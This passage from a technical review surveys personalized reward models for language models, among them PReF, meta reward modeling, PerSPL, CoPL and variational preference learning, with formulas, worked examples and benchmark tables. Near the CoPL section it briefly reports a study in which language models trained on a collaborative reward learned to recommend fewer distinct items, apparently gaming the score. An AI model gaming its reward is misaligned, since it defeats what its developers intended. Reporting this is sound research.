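V_within is how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same user, averaged over users. V_between is how much the average loss varies from user to user. A uniform model that suits the majority has a low average loss for them and a high one for the minority, so its V_between is large.

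The proof averages each rater's n losses into a single number because one rater's comparisons share that rater's taste and so are not independent draws from the population. The m averages are independent of each other, and each has variance V_within / n + V_between. Asking the same rater more questions shrinks V_within / n but gives no information about other raters. V_between therefore stays the same, and the bound can approach zero only if the number of raters grows.

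This example assumes a budget of 1,000 comparisons, 95% confidence (so g = ln 40, about 3.69), V_within = 0.04 and V_between = 0.02.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.297 |
| 10 | unlimited | 0.296 |

For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different rater. With only ten raters, even unlimited comparisons hardly lower it.

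These figures exaggerate the contrast, though. The bound for ten raters would still be 0.246 if both variances were zero, because the formula allows for very unlucky samples when m is small. The standard error of the training loss, √((V_within / n + V_between) / m), is a simpler measure. It is about 0.008 for 1,000 raters and 0.045 for ten, a sixfold difference compared with thirteenfold for the bound.

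A developer also can't train a personalized model on one comparison per rater, because a single choice gives too little information about that rater's weights. To apply their theory to new users, Barreto and colleagues treat adaptation as part of the model, which fits a user's weights to a few comparisons and then predicts another. If fitting takes ten comparisons, each rater must supply at least eleven, so the budget covers about 90 raters. With the same variances, the bound is then about 0.085.

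In their simulations, accuracy rose with the number of raters, but each rater had roughly the same number of training comparisons in every run, so the total number of comparisons rose too. The simulations therefore don't show the best split between more raters and more comparisons per rater.

### When users agree

The bound above holds for one fixed model, but training picks the model with the lowest training loss from a vast number of candidates, and the winner may owe its place partly to luck. A further result covers this. Let N be the smallest number of models such that every candidate has nearly the same loss, within α, as one of them on every possible comparison. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true loss of the trained model exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

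2 × (B + 2α)

where B is the earlier bound with g = ln(2N/δ) and with the variances of the candidate whose loss varies most. The result holds for the α that makes the total smallest. Because N appears inside a logarithm, a richer set of candidates costs less than one might fear. With 1,000 raters, one comparison each and the same variances as before, raising N from a million to a trillion increases 2B from 0.104 to 0.145.

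A user-aware model can ignore the user, so its candidates include every uniform model and many more, which makes N larger. If all users have the same preferences, the best candidate is a uniform model, so the larger N is a drawback with no benefit. If users disagree, the best user-aware candidate has a lower true loss, and it may also serve users more evenly, which reduces V_between. We can't calculate the break-even point from the theory because nobody knows N or the variances for a real population.

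### Choosing the next question

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) focuses on new users. Its method, PReF, is a reward-feature model that chooses each question based on the user's earlier answers.

PReF first needs good features, called base reward functions. Because training the features and the users' weights together can get stuck at a poor solution, PReF starts from a table like LoRe's, but with a column for each pair of answers and the user's choice in each cell. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to approximate a table by the product of two thinner ones, gives starting weights for every user and starting feature values for every pair. The network learns to reproduce these feature values from the text. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss then adjusts the network and the weights together, with a penalty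 on large weights. Without the SVD start or the penalty, results varied more between training runs.

The decomposition also helps with choosing the number of features, because it ranks the patterns in the table by size. In a simulated version of PRISM, the sizes levelled off at about six patterns, which was also where extra features stopped helping much. The table works only if many users judge the same pairs, and PRISM participants seldom did, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants, based on their survey answers, and collected 50 judgments for each pair.

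A new user's first question is random. After each answer, PReF refits the user's weights, again with a penalty of strength β on large ones. It then computes a matrix that measures how firmly the answers so far pin down the weights in each direction:

H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The sum runs over the questions already asked. For each one, d is the difference between the two answers' features and p is the predicted chance of preferring the first. The next question is the pair with the largest value of

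dᵀ H⁻¹ d

This is the pair whose predicted reward gap could be furthest off, given what the earlier answers leave open.

Suppose there are two features and β is 1. The user has compared one pair of answers, which differed by 2 on the first feature and not at all on the second. The fitted weight on the first feature is then about 0.52, and H is 1.77 for the first feature and 1 for the second. Another pair like the first would score 4 / 1.77, about 2.3. A pair that differs by 2 on only the second feature would score 4, so PReF selects that pair. It can search a pool for such a pair or have a language model generate two answers that differ in the most uncertain direction.

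The score doesn't account for how predictable the user's choice is. A pair with very different features can score high even when the model can already predict the choice with near certainty and the answer would therefore add little information.

With simulated users, 15 chosen questions gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. In another test, GPT-4o played 84 users with two traits each, such as a taste for formal and concise answers. Personalized answers beat unpersonalized ones 77% of the time after 5 comparisons, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. A reward model trained only on one user's comparisons needed more than 500 of them to reach its full accuracy.

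Other methods change what the system asks about. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), the system generates several responses to the user's current prompt, asks the user to compare some of them, and returns one of the set. The questions are always relevant, but the user has to answer them before getting a reply. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system that learns beforehand which preferences tend to go together, so an answer about one criterion also informs its guess about others. It picks questions by how much information they should yield and needs no retraining for a new user. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) adjusts the network itself. It finds a few directions in which the parameters moved during initial training, then updates an estimate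 of where they should lie along those directions after each answer.

### The test with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each saw 30 prompts with two answers and picked the better one or neither. PReF selected the first 15 prompts and used the volunteer's choices to fit that volunteer's weights. The last 15 were random and served as the test, but the volunteers didn't know about this split.

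The test compared two answers, each limited to a single short paragraph. One was GPT-4o's original answer. For the other, GPT-4o revised that answer many times using random combinations of styles, and PReF picked the revision with the highest personal reward. Volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some preferred it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The features came entirely from the 84 simulated users, so this result shows that they carried over at least partly to real people.

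It is less clear how much of the 67% comes from personalization. The personalized answer was always a revision and the answer it was compared with never was, so the figure may partly reflect a general preference for the revisions. Showing each volunteer a revision picked for someone else would have separated the two effects. All the volunteers also answered chosen questions, so the study does not show whether choosing questions works better than asking random ones with human users.

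### A better place to start

PReF's penalty pulls a new user's weights towards zero until the user's answers outweigh it. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes meta reward modeling, which instead learns the starting weights that work best after a little adaptation. The model is again a weighted sum of shared features, and training has an inner and an outer loop.

The inner loop copies the current starting weights for a rater and takes one gradient step on 10% of that rater's comparisons. The outer loop measures the loss of the adjusted weights on the other 90% and updates the shared features and the starting weights to reduce it. Training therefore optimizes the starting weights for how well the model predicts after the gradient step, rather than before it.

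A single gradient step can change the predicted preference a lot. In the earlier example, the two outputs have feature values (2, 1) and (1, 3), and starting weights of (0.5, 0.5) give the first output a 38% chance of being chosen. If the user picks the first output, one plain gradient step of size 0.5 moves the weights to about (0.81, −0.12) and raises that chance to 74%.

Cai and colleagues also give more weight to raters whose preferences the model still predicts badly after the inner step. They multiply each rater's loss L by σ((L − τ) / 0.5), where τ is the median loss across raters. A loss 0.5 above τ is multiplied by 0.73, and one 0.5 below it by 0.27. A high loss can come from unusual taste or from inconsistent answers, and the formula weights both in the same way.

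Meta reward modeling was tested on PRISM and on TL;DR, the collection of judged summaries, with results averaged over 20 random divisions into seen and unseen users. Most rival methods, including LoRe, used features from an older version of the Skywork reward model. Meta reward modeling got its best results with a newer version, so the table shows results for both versions. The figures are accuracy on unseen users.

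| | Uniform model | LoRe | Meta reward modeling, older features | Meta reward modeling, newer features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% | 65.2% |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen worker | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen worker | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 69.8% |

With the same features, the gain over a uniform model is 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 to 1.3 on TL;DR. LoRe and PAL did worse than the uniform model on PRISM. In theory, this can happen when users differ little or supply too few comparisons.

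Removing the learned starting point lowered accuracy on unseen PRISM users from 64.9% to 63.1%, and removing the extra weight on hard cases lowered it to 64.5%. For the worst-predicted tenth of users, the extra weight raised accuracy from 37.2% to 37.9%. Accuracy for this group is hard to interpret because the average user had only about six conversations, half of them for testing. With so few comparisons, accuracy will fall below 50% for some users by chance. Giving the model more than two features made no noticeable difference.

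### Learning from responses nobody has judged

Language models can produce responses far faster than people can compare them. *PerSPL* describes a method that predicts which unlabeled responses each user would like and trains on those predictions as well as on the user's comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry loss makes this difficult because it depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. The model has ranked both pairs correctly, but the rejected response at 100 scores far above the chosen response at 1, so no single threshold can separate liked from disliked responses. PerSPL adds a penalty on the square of each pair's average score, which pulls that average towards zero. If fully centered, both pairs would score 0.5 and −0.5.

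1. The model learns from the labeled comparisons with the centering penalty.
2. For each user, the method fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. The curve estimates the chance that a response with a given score is one that the user chose.
3. It applies the curve to the unlabeled responses. With a threshold of 0.8, it marks a response as liked if the estimate is above 0.8 and disliked if it is below 0.2, and it sets the rest aside.
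4. It restarts the model and trains it on the comparisons and the marks together, then repeats the cycle.

The same response can be labeled as liked for one user and disliked for another. These pseudo-labels are the model's own predictions, so they contain no new evidence about anyone's taste. Training on them can help the model apply what it has learned to a wider range of responses, but it can also reinforce the model's mistakes. Without centering, training on pseudo-labels lowered accuracy for users seen in training by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

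The tests included TL;DR and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 is a collection of answers that people rated on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and each of its simulated users weighs these qualities differently. The table gives accuracy on unseen users. The uniform model here is the newer Skywork model without further training.

| | Uniform model | LoRe | Meta reward modeling | PerSPL, comparisons only | PerSPL |
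|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, varied users | 67.4% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| HelpSteer2, more varied users | 62.6% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 65.0% |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen worker | 64.6% | 68.4% | 69.8% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen worker | 64.6% | 67.7% | 69.6% | 70.3% | 70.3% |

PerSPL has the highest accuracy, or ties for it, in every row, but little of its lead over the uniform model comes from the unlabeled responses. They added 0.5 to 1.8 points for seen users but only 0 to 0.6 for unseen users, where just one of the four gains was clearly different from zero. On TL;DR, the version trained only on comparisons beat LoRe by 1.1 and 2.6 points, even though it has the same architecture and centering alone barely changes its accuracy. Differences in training settings therefore seem to have mattered more there than the unlabeled responses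 did.

The largest gain with real people was on Chatbot Arena. With 12 comparisons from each unseen user, PerSPL reached 81.0%, against 78.4% for LoRe and 78.1% for a uniform model trained on the same data. The 95% interval for its lead over LoRe is 1.1 to 4.3 points, but this comes from five runs that reshuffled the same 38 active users, so it understates the uncertainty for other users.

In a test on PersonalLLM with a fifth of the labels deliberately reversed, unlabeled responses added 3.2 points when they came from the same language models as the labeled ones, but only 0.7 points when they came from two other models. PerSPL also needs a new user to make some choices before it has a curve to fit.

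## Learning from similar users through a preference graph

Most of the methods so far estimate a new user's weights from that user's comparisons alone. Lee and colleagues see this as a weakness when comparisons are scarce, because users often share tastes that could make up for the missing data. Recommender systems have long handled scarce ratings by also using the choices of similar people. Choi and colleagues apply this idea to reward models in CoPL (collaborative preference learning).

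### From films to generated text

Collaborative filtering assumes that people who agreed before are likely to agree again. Film ratings, for example, form a mostly empty table like LoRe's, with viewers as rows and films as columns. To predict how a viewer would rate a film, the system finds people who rated other films similarly and averages their ratings of this one, giving more weight to the most similar people. It needs no information about the film itself. *ASPIRE* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, describes such a table as a two-sided graph, with users on one side, items on the other, and a link between each user and every item they have interacted with.

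Many people watch the same film, so its ratings accumulate over time. But a language model writes a new answer for each request, and often only one person reads it. Almost every generated text therefore has what recommender researchers call the cold-start problem, the lack of ratings for a new item.

Comparisons also carry different information from clicks or purchases. Many graph methods treat each link as a sign that the user likes the item. But picking answer A over answer B shows only that the user prefers A, not that they think A is good, and it is also evidence against B. *Graph-based Collaborative Ranking* (2016) handles this by giving each preference, such as "A over B", its own node. That node links to the users who stated the preference, to a node representing A as desirable, and to a node representing B as undesirable.

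### Building the graph

CoPL starts from a fixed survey, so that different users judge the same responses. Each question has a prompt and two responses, and each user answers a few questions chosen at random. The graph has a node for every user and every response. When a user picks one response over the other, the user's node gets a "liked" link to the chosen response and a "disliked" link to the rejected one.

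In the example below, Users 1 and 3 have no responses in common, but each shares a pair with User 2.

| | Response a | Response b | Response c | Response d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | liked | disliked | | |
| User 2 | liked | disliked | liked | disliked |
| User 3 | | | liked | disliked |

This path of liked responses connects them:

User 1 — a — User 2 — c — User 3

CoPL gives each node an embedding of 512 numbers, random at first, and updates all the embeddings in rounds. In each round, a user's new embedding combines the old one with messages from the responses that the user liked or disliked. This is called message passing. For user u, the sum of the messages is

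m_u = W₀ e_u + Σ_liked α (W₁ e_r + W₂ (e_r ⊙ e_u)) + Σ_disliked β (W₃ e_r + W₄ (e_r ⊙ e_u))

Here e_u and e_r are the embeddings of the user and a response, and ⊙ multiplies them number by number, which emphasizes where they match. W₀ to W₄ are learned matrices. Liked and disliked responses have separate matrices, so they can change the user's embedding differently. The new embedding is ψ(m_u), where ψ leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The same formula, with its own matrices, updates each response's embedding from its users.

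The factor α is 1 / √(n_u n_r), where n_u is the number of responses the user liked and n_r is the number of users who liked the response. It is 0.71 for the link between User 1 and response a, and 0.5 for the link between User 2 and a. A response that many people like therefore has less influence on each of them. The factor β does the same for disliked responses.

Information moves one link per round. User 3's embedding affects response c in the first round, User 2 in the second, response a in the third and User 1 in the fourth. CoPL runs four rounds, just enough to connect Users 1 and 3.

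After the last round, the score of a response for a user is the inner product of their embeddings:

s(u, r) = ⟨e_u, e_r⟩

Training adjusts the starting embeddings and the matrices to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss on these scores plus a penalty on large parameters. Users who make the same choices on the same or linked questions tend to get similar embeddings.

On a two-type survey, the graph predicted 84.8% of held-out choices correctly. Removing the disliked links lowered this to 72.9%. Removing ψ and the matrices instead, a simplification that works well in recommender systems, lowered it to 80.6%.

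### Reading new responses

The graph cannot score a response that was not in the survey, because that response has no embedding. CoPL therefore also trains a language model that takes the response as input and outputs a reward. The user embedding from the graph personalizes this reward by selecting which parts of the language model to use.

Those parts are pairs of thin LoRA matrices, which Choi and colleagues call experts. All users share one expert. Of eight further experts, each user gets one, which a small network called a gate picks from the user embedding. The change to a weight matrix for user u is

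ΔW_u = A_s B_s + w A_k B_k

where A_s B_s is the shared expert, A_k B_k is the chosen one, and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength that the gate assigns to it. The gate can group users differently in each layer of the language model, so eight experts allow many more than eight combinations. The shared expert can learn what everyone likes, while the others specialize. In the tests, users of the same type mostly got the same expert, and some experts went unused.

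### Placing a new user

An unseen user first answers a few survey questions. CoPL then looks for training users who liked at least one of the same responses and checks how well the graph's predictions for each of them fit the new user's choices. The fit of neighbour u is

γ_u = Σ log σ(s(u, chosen) − s(u, rejected))

summed over the new user's comparisons. The neighbour doesn't have to have judged all of these pairs, since the graph supplies predictions for the missing ones. The new user's embedding is the average of the neighbours' embeddings, weighted in proportion to exp(γ_u / κ). The number κ controls how strongly the average favours the best matches. No training takes place.

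Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a new user who has made two choices. The graph gives three neighbours these probabilities of making the same choices. The last two columns show the resulting weights for κ = 1, which matches their illustration, and for κ = 0.07, which they used in their experiments.

| | First choice | Second choice | Weight, κ = 1 | Weight, κ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
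| Neighbour 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Neighbour 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Neighbour 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

With κ = 0.07, the new user's embedding is nearly a copy of the best-matching user's embedding. This works well if the population contains thousands of users with exactly the same taste, as it does in most of the experiments. It is riskier with real people, because the best match on a handful of questions may differ from the new user on everything else.

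On four simulated types, this procedure predicted 61.6% of unseen users' choices, compared with 59.9% for a plain average of the neighbours and 59.2% for a new embedding fitted by gradient descent. Sixteen comparisons are too few to determine 512 numbers, and averaging avoids the problem by keeping the new user among the existing ones. But a person whose taste is unlike any mixture of the neighbours' has no suitable place in the graph.

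### Results on simulated users

The main experiments used the later version of UF-P, which had 10,000 simulated users and 25,993 survey pairs. Each user judged eight pairs when there were two user types and 16 when there were four. Choi and colleagues also simulated users for two other collections. In TL;DR, half the users preferred shorter summaries and half longer ones. In PersonalLLM, a different mix of four reward models' scores determined each user's preferences.

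The paper compares CoPL with a uniform model, earlier personalized methods and an "oracle". The oracle is a separate reward model for each type of user, trained on every survey pair with that type's answers. The table gives accuracy on unseen users, using Gemma 2B as the language model.

| | Uniform model | Variational preference learning | PAL | CoPL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P, two types | 62.8% | 60.8% | 59.8% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
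| UF-P, four types | 55.7% | 54.0% | 57.1% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| TL;DR, short or long | 50.1% | 49.4% | 49.5% | 96.7% | 72.6% |
| PersonalLLM | 63.0% | 71.3% | 65.9% | 75.7% | none |

On 100 unseen users, CoPL beat the uniform model by about six points with four types but by only about one point with two types, which is within the noise for a test of that size. On the 10,000 seen users, its lead with two types was a more reliable two points. The results hardly changed when the number of comparisons varied between users, from 1 to 15 with two types and from 1 to 31 with four.

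The TL;DR result casts doubt on the oracle as an upper limit. A model trained only on users who prefer short summaries should learn to pick the shorter one, yet the oracle got more than a quarter of the choices wrong. CoPL used the same language model and got about 3% wrong. Choi and colleagues attribute this gap to the benefit of learning several tastes together. The gap seems too large for that benefit alone to explain, and the oracle's training may have gone badly. The other personalized methods scored no better than chance on this simple difference in taste, so CoPL's lead over them may partly reflect how they were set up.

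Splitting the two-type results for seen users into common and controversial pairs shows where the two-point gain comes from.

| | Common pairs | Controversial pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform model | 74.5% | 49.9% | 61.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 72.7% | 50.3% | 61.1% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| CoPL | 71.2% | 56.9% | 63.8% |
| Oracle | 71.9% | 57.7% | 64.5% |

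CoPL gained seven points on controversial pairs and lost about three on common ones. It did better overall because the two types of user disagreed on about half the pairs. With the same gain and loss, CoPL would do worse than the uniform model on any test where fewer than about a third of the pairs were controversial. Pick-a-Pic's raters disagreed on only about 6% of the pairs they rated in common.

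The graph accounts for most of CoPL's advantage on four user types. When Choi and colleagues replaced the graph's user embeddings with ones learned directly by the reward model, accuracy on seen users fell from 62.6% to 56.8%, barely above the uniform model's 56.2%. When they instead replaced the experts with a single wider set of LoRA matrices and fed in the user embedding as an extra input, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

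This ablation does not isolate the benefit of message passing, though. A low-rank factorization of the survey table would also connect Users 1 and 3 in the example, since training would give all three users similar weights. Choi and colleagues did not test user embeddings from such a factorization, so a simpler method might have done as well.

They also varied the number of users. Accuracy fell with 5,000 users but recovered when each user gave twice as many comparisons, so the total number of comparisons seems to have mattered more here than the number of users. This is unsurprising with two or four types of user, because 5,000 users already include many of each type. Barreto and colleagues' argument for recruiting more raters applies to populations in which each new person can have preferences that earlier raters didn't.

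### Why the graph outscores the language model

The graph alone correctly predicted 84% to 90% of held-out choices, while the language model that reads the responses was right about 62% to 64% of the time. Their tasks differed, because the graph predicted choices between survey responses that other users had already judged, while the language model judged responses from outside the survey.

The graph needs to do little more than sort the simulated users into types and look up what others of the same type chose. The two-type survey collected 80,000 comparisons on 25,993 pairs, and the four-type survey collected 160,000, so each pair received about 1.5 judgments from each type of user in both surveys. If pairs were assigned at random, there is roughly a 79% chance that at least one user of a given type judged a given pair. Simulated users of the same type always agree, so copying that user's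 choice where it exists and guessing otherwise would be right about 89% of the time.

The language model has to work out from the text alone which response GPT-4 scored higher for, for instance, honesty. Even the oracle, which has the correct type for every user, reached only 64.5% on two types and 61.5% on four. The main difficulty on UF-P is thus judging the responses, not identifying the user.

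Choi and colleagues suggest that a small language model misses subtle differences of style, but accuracy on four user types rose only from 62.6% with Gemma 2B to 62.9% with a 7B model and 63.2% in a single run with a 27B model. The labels may be part of the problem. If GPT-4 gave a response an odd score, that score affects the choices of every simulated user of that type. The graph can then reproduce those choices from other users' choices, but the text gives no basis for predicting them. Real people make separate mistakes, so looking up a similar person's choice would work less well.

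The graph's predictions also failed to improve the language model. Choi and colleagues used the graph to fill in every user's answer to every survey question, then trained the reward model on the completed table. Accuracy fell from 63.8% to 62.8% on two types and from 62.6% to 62.3% on four types. The researchers attribute the drop to errors in the filled-in answers.

### Overlap, clean types and minorities

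CoPL needs users to judge some of the same responses. PRISM participants seldom did, so a graph of their ratings would split into mostly disconnected pieces. A service could instead give all its users a common questionnaire. Each new user would also have to answer it, because CoPL's placement formula only works with responses already in the graph. Choices users make in their own conversations would not help place them.

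The questionnaire also has to include questions on which people disagree. Choi and colleagues note that a new user who judges mostly common pairs, on which users agree, reveals little about their taste. If two types of user disagree on half the pairs, eight random questions will almost always include one of those pairs. If they disagreed on only 6% of pairs, eight random questions would miss all of them about 60% of the time, so choosing the questions, as PReF does, would matter much more.

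The simulated users are also unusually easy to group, especially in UF-P, where they fall into a few types and make no errors. PersonalLLM is a harder test because no two users have the same weights, and CoPL still beat the uniform model by almost 13 points. But the random draw puts most of a typical user's weight on one of the four reward models, so users still fall roughly into four types. Choi and colleagues also removed the pairs on which all four reward models agreed, which favours personalized methods.

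The method is less accurate for small groups of users than the balanced tests suggest. In the four-type test, accuracy for users who value helpfulness fell from 71.6% to 64.2% when their share of the population dropped from 25% to 10%. For users who value truthfulness, the same drop lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 52.6%. The graph still separated the types clearly, so the loss probably arises in the reward model, which is trained on fewer comparisons from the smaller group. Choi and colleagues suggest correcting for this by giving more weight to badly predicted comparisons during training.

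All of these results come from simulated raters, even on TL;DR, where the summaries are real but the choices between them follow a rule about length. Lee and colleagues compared methods on real choices but did not include CoPL.

### Linking users without shared items

One way around the need for overlap is to compare users by what they write. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoPersona*, build a graph of users from their text histories. A language model first proposes a short list of facets, such as tone or values, that distinguish groups of users. It then summarizes each user on each facet and rates how much evidence supports the summary. For each facet, the strength of the link between users u and v is

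ω(u) ω(v) cos(e_u, e_v)

where cos measures the similarity of the two summaries' embeddings and ω is lower for a summary with weak evidence. Each user keeps links only to their closest matches.

Because each facet has its own links, two people can be close in tone and far apart in values. If a user's history contains no evidence about tone, the method finds people who resemble the user in other ways and borrows their tone. This works only if the facets are related. People with similar values may well differ in tone, and then the borrowed tone is wrong. Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains over other methods, but they personalize the text generator directly instead of training a reward model, so their results can't be compared with CoPL's.

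*From Correctness to Preference* (2026) presents a reward model for AI agents that also links users and items in a graph, but adds text. It learns item embeddings from the graph and trains a text encoder to map each item's description close to that item's embedding. Such an encoder could in principle place a new item in the same embedding space before anyone has judged it, which CoPL's graph cannot do.

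Using a personalized score from collaborative filtering as a training reward does not guarantee personalized results. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) studies language models that learn to recommend items by maximizing such scores. The scoring model ranked items differently for different users when it ranked the catalogue directly, but the language models trained on its scores tended to recommend fewer distinct items across all users, even when accuracy changed little. The paper traces this to the part of an item's score that is the same for everyone, and proposes correcting the reward item by item.

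## Inferring a hidden user vector from a few choices

CoPL can place a new user only through survey questions that earlier users have answered, and most reward-feature models must fit new weights for each person. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains a network that takes anyone's comparisons and estimates that person's taste, even if nobody else has judged the same pairs. Later methods, including Lee and colleagues' variational reward factorization, use similar networks. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts the idea to training that keeps users' data on separate machines.

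### An encoder and a decoder

The method assumes that a hidden vector z describes each user's taste. An encoder estimates z from the user's comparisons, and a decoder uses z to compute the reward of an output. Because a few choices are seldom enough to determine what someone likes, the encoder produces a normal distribution for each number in z, with mean μ and standard deviation s.

1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response in the user's comparisons into an embedding.
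2. A small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses into one vector per comparison.
3. An attention layer, which learns how much each comparison should count, merges these vectors into the means and standard deviations of z.
4. The method draws a z from these curves and attaches it to the embedding of a new response, from which the decoder computes a reward.

The encoder approximates the result of applying Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all users are A from the earlier two-feature example and half are B. A picks the first output 73% of the time and B picks it 12% of the time. After a user picks the first output once, the probability that this user is A rises from 50% to 86%. A second such pick raises it to 97%. With many possible tastes instead of two, the exact calculation would have to cover every possible z, so the encoder learns an approximation.

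Training maximizes this quantity, averaged over users and their comparisons:

E[log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z))] − β KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the log-likelihood of the user's choices under the Bradley-Terry model, averaged over draws of z. It rewards the encoder for putting useful information into z and the decoder for using it. In the second term, q is the encoder's distribution for this user and p is the prior, the distribution that the model assumes before seeing any choices. The prior is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. For one dimension it equals

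½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

This penalty is 0 if μ is 0 and s is 1, and about 2.3 if μ is 2 and s is 0.5. It therefore penalizes confident estimates about a user, and β sets its weight. Without it, the encoder could give each rater a precise code far from everyone else's, and new users' codes might fall in gaps where the decoder has had no training. When β is 1, the whole expression is a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

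### Simulated robots

Poddar and colleagues first tested the method on simulated control tasks. In one, an agent moves through a maze to a goal that it has to infer from a user's comparisons of positions. In another, a robot arm puts a box in one of two places. In a third, a household robot puts a bowl in one of five places. In the fourth, a robot tidies a kitchen for users who sort objects either by material or by function.

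For the maze and the robot arm, the researchers trained a single policy (the network that chooses the agent's actions) with z as an extra input. During training, they drew a z from the prior for each recorded sequence of movements and computed the rewards that a user with that z would give. At test time, the encoder inferred z from a new user's comparisons.

Comparisons do not fix the scale of rewards, so one z could produce rewards many times larger than another's and dominate training. Poddar and colleagues solved this by replacing the reward of a state with the average probability that the user prefers it to other states in the data. This average amounts to a personal Borda count and always lies between 0 and 1.

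Policies trained on a uniform reward model went to the wrong goal in the maze or favored one location regardless of the user. Policies trained with variational preference learning succeeded more often in all four tasks, and in the maze they came close to a policy that knew each user's goal. The method also kept its advantage with 100 simulated users who each ranked the five places for the bowl differently or nearly so. (Five places allow only 120 rankings.)

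### Choosing questions from the uncertainty in z

Because the encoder outputs a distribution over z, a system can look for the questions whose answers would narrow that distribution most. Poddar and colleagues sample many small sets of questions from the training data and compute each set's information gain, which is how much the answers should reduce uncertainty about z. In the control tasks, asking the best set worked as well as asking twice as many random questions.

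PReF picks each question based on the user's earlier answers, whereas this search runs once after training and gives all new users the same questions. The search also treats all combinations of answers as equally likely, so, like PReF's score, it can favor a question whose answer the model could already predict.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems. Its encoder updates an estimate of z after each survey answer. The system then draws 64 values of z, uses them to estimate how the person might answer each remaining question, and asks the question expected to reveal the most about a set of target answers. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a fixed fraction of what the first was expected to reveal.

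They tested this on American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, whose answers they converted into choices between opposing statements, such as whether or not religion is important in the person's life. The system stopped after an average of 8 of 131 questions. By then it had achieved 93.5% of the accuracy gain available from all of a person's answers. A standard adaptive test, which places each person on a single scale, achieved at most 42% at any stopping threshold they tried. On PrimeX, a smaller survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, the two methods did about equally well.

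### Results on text

Poddar and colleagues built a simple language test, a dataset called Pets. GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals, and two types of simulated user chose between sentences. Both types like birds most and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. The encoder received one to four dog-or-cat choices from the same user. On UF-P, it received up to eight of the user's choices, drawn from a fixed pool, as in a survey. The table gives accuracy with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

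| | Pets, all pairs | Pets, dogs against cats | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform model | 94.9% | 63.3% | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| Variational preference learning | 100% | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% |

The method still beat the uniform model on UF-P when the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices the encoder saw. With half of them reversed, the choices contained no information about the user, and accuracy fell to the uniform model's level. Personalization also did no harm when the data came only from the honesty user and there were no differences between users to learn. In that test, the two models scored 77.2% and 77.0%.

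However, Poddar and colleagues set β to 0 for UF-P, which removes the penalty. Any spread in z then only adds noise to the decoder's input, so training tends to shrink the spread, which no longer meaningfully measures uncertainty. These experiments show that an encoder can identify a user's type from a few choices, but they do not test the full objective on realistic text.

### When the decoder ignores the user

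Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder often ends up giving every user the same distribution. The decoder then gets no information about the individual user, so the model predicts the same preferences for everyone. This failure is called posterior collapse because the encoder's distribution over z is called the posterior. Researchers already knew of it in other models with an encoder and a decoder, but Kim and Kim were the first to report it in preference learning.

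The encoder's collapse to the prior has two suggested causes. Choices between long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so z carries little useful information early in training. The decoder also receives the full prompt and response and can predict many choices from the text alone. Once the decoder stops using z, the likelihood term no longer trains the encoder to distinguish between users. Only the penalty still affects the encoder, and it is smallest when the encoder outputs the prior for every user. In the collapsed runs, the means and log-variances carried some signal at first and then drifted to 0, which matches the prior exactly. Replacing z with random noise hardly changed the decoder's predictions.

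On UF-P, the penalty was too weak to make collapse the best solution. The largest β that Kim and Kim tried there was 0.00003, so even a divergence of 100 would add only 0.003 to the loss. Raising accuracy from 57% to 62% with well-calibrated probabilities would lower the loss by about 0.02. A model that used z would therefore have had a lower training loss, but training did not produce one.

The filtering in the original UF-P-2 helps explain why Poddar and colleagues did not run into this problem there. It left only controversial pairs, on which the decoder cannot beat chance without using z. Kim and Kim's version must contain many pairs on which the types agree, because their uniform model scored 62% on two types, so the two papers' UF-P figures are not comparable.

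### Swapping every choice
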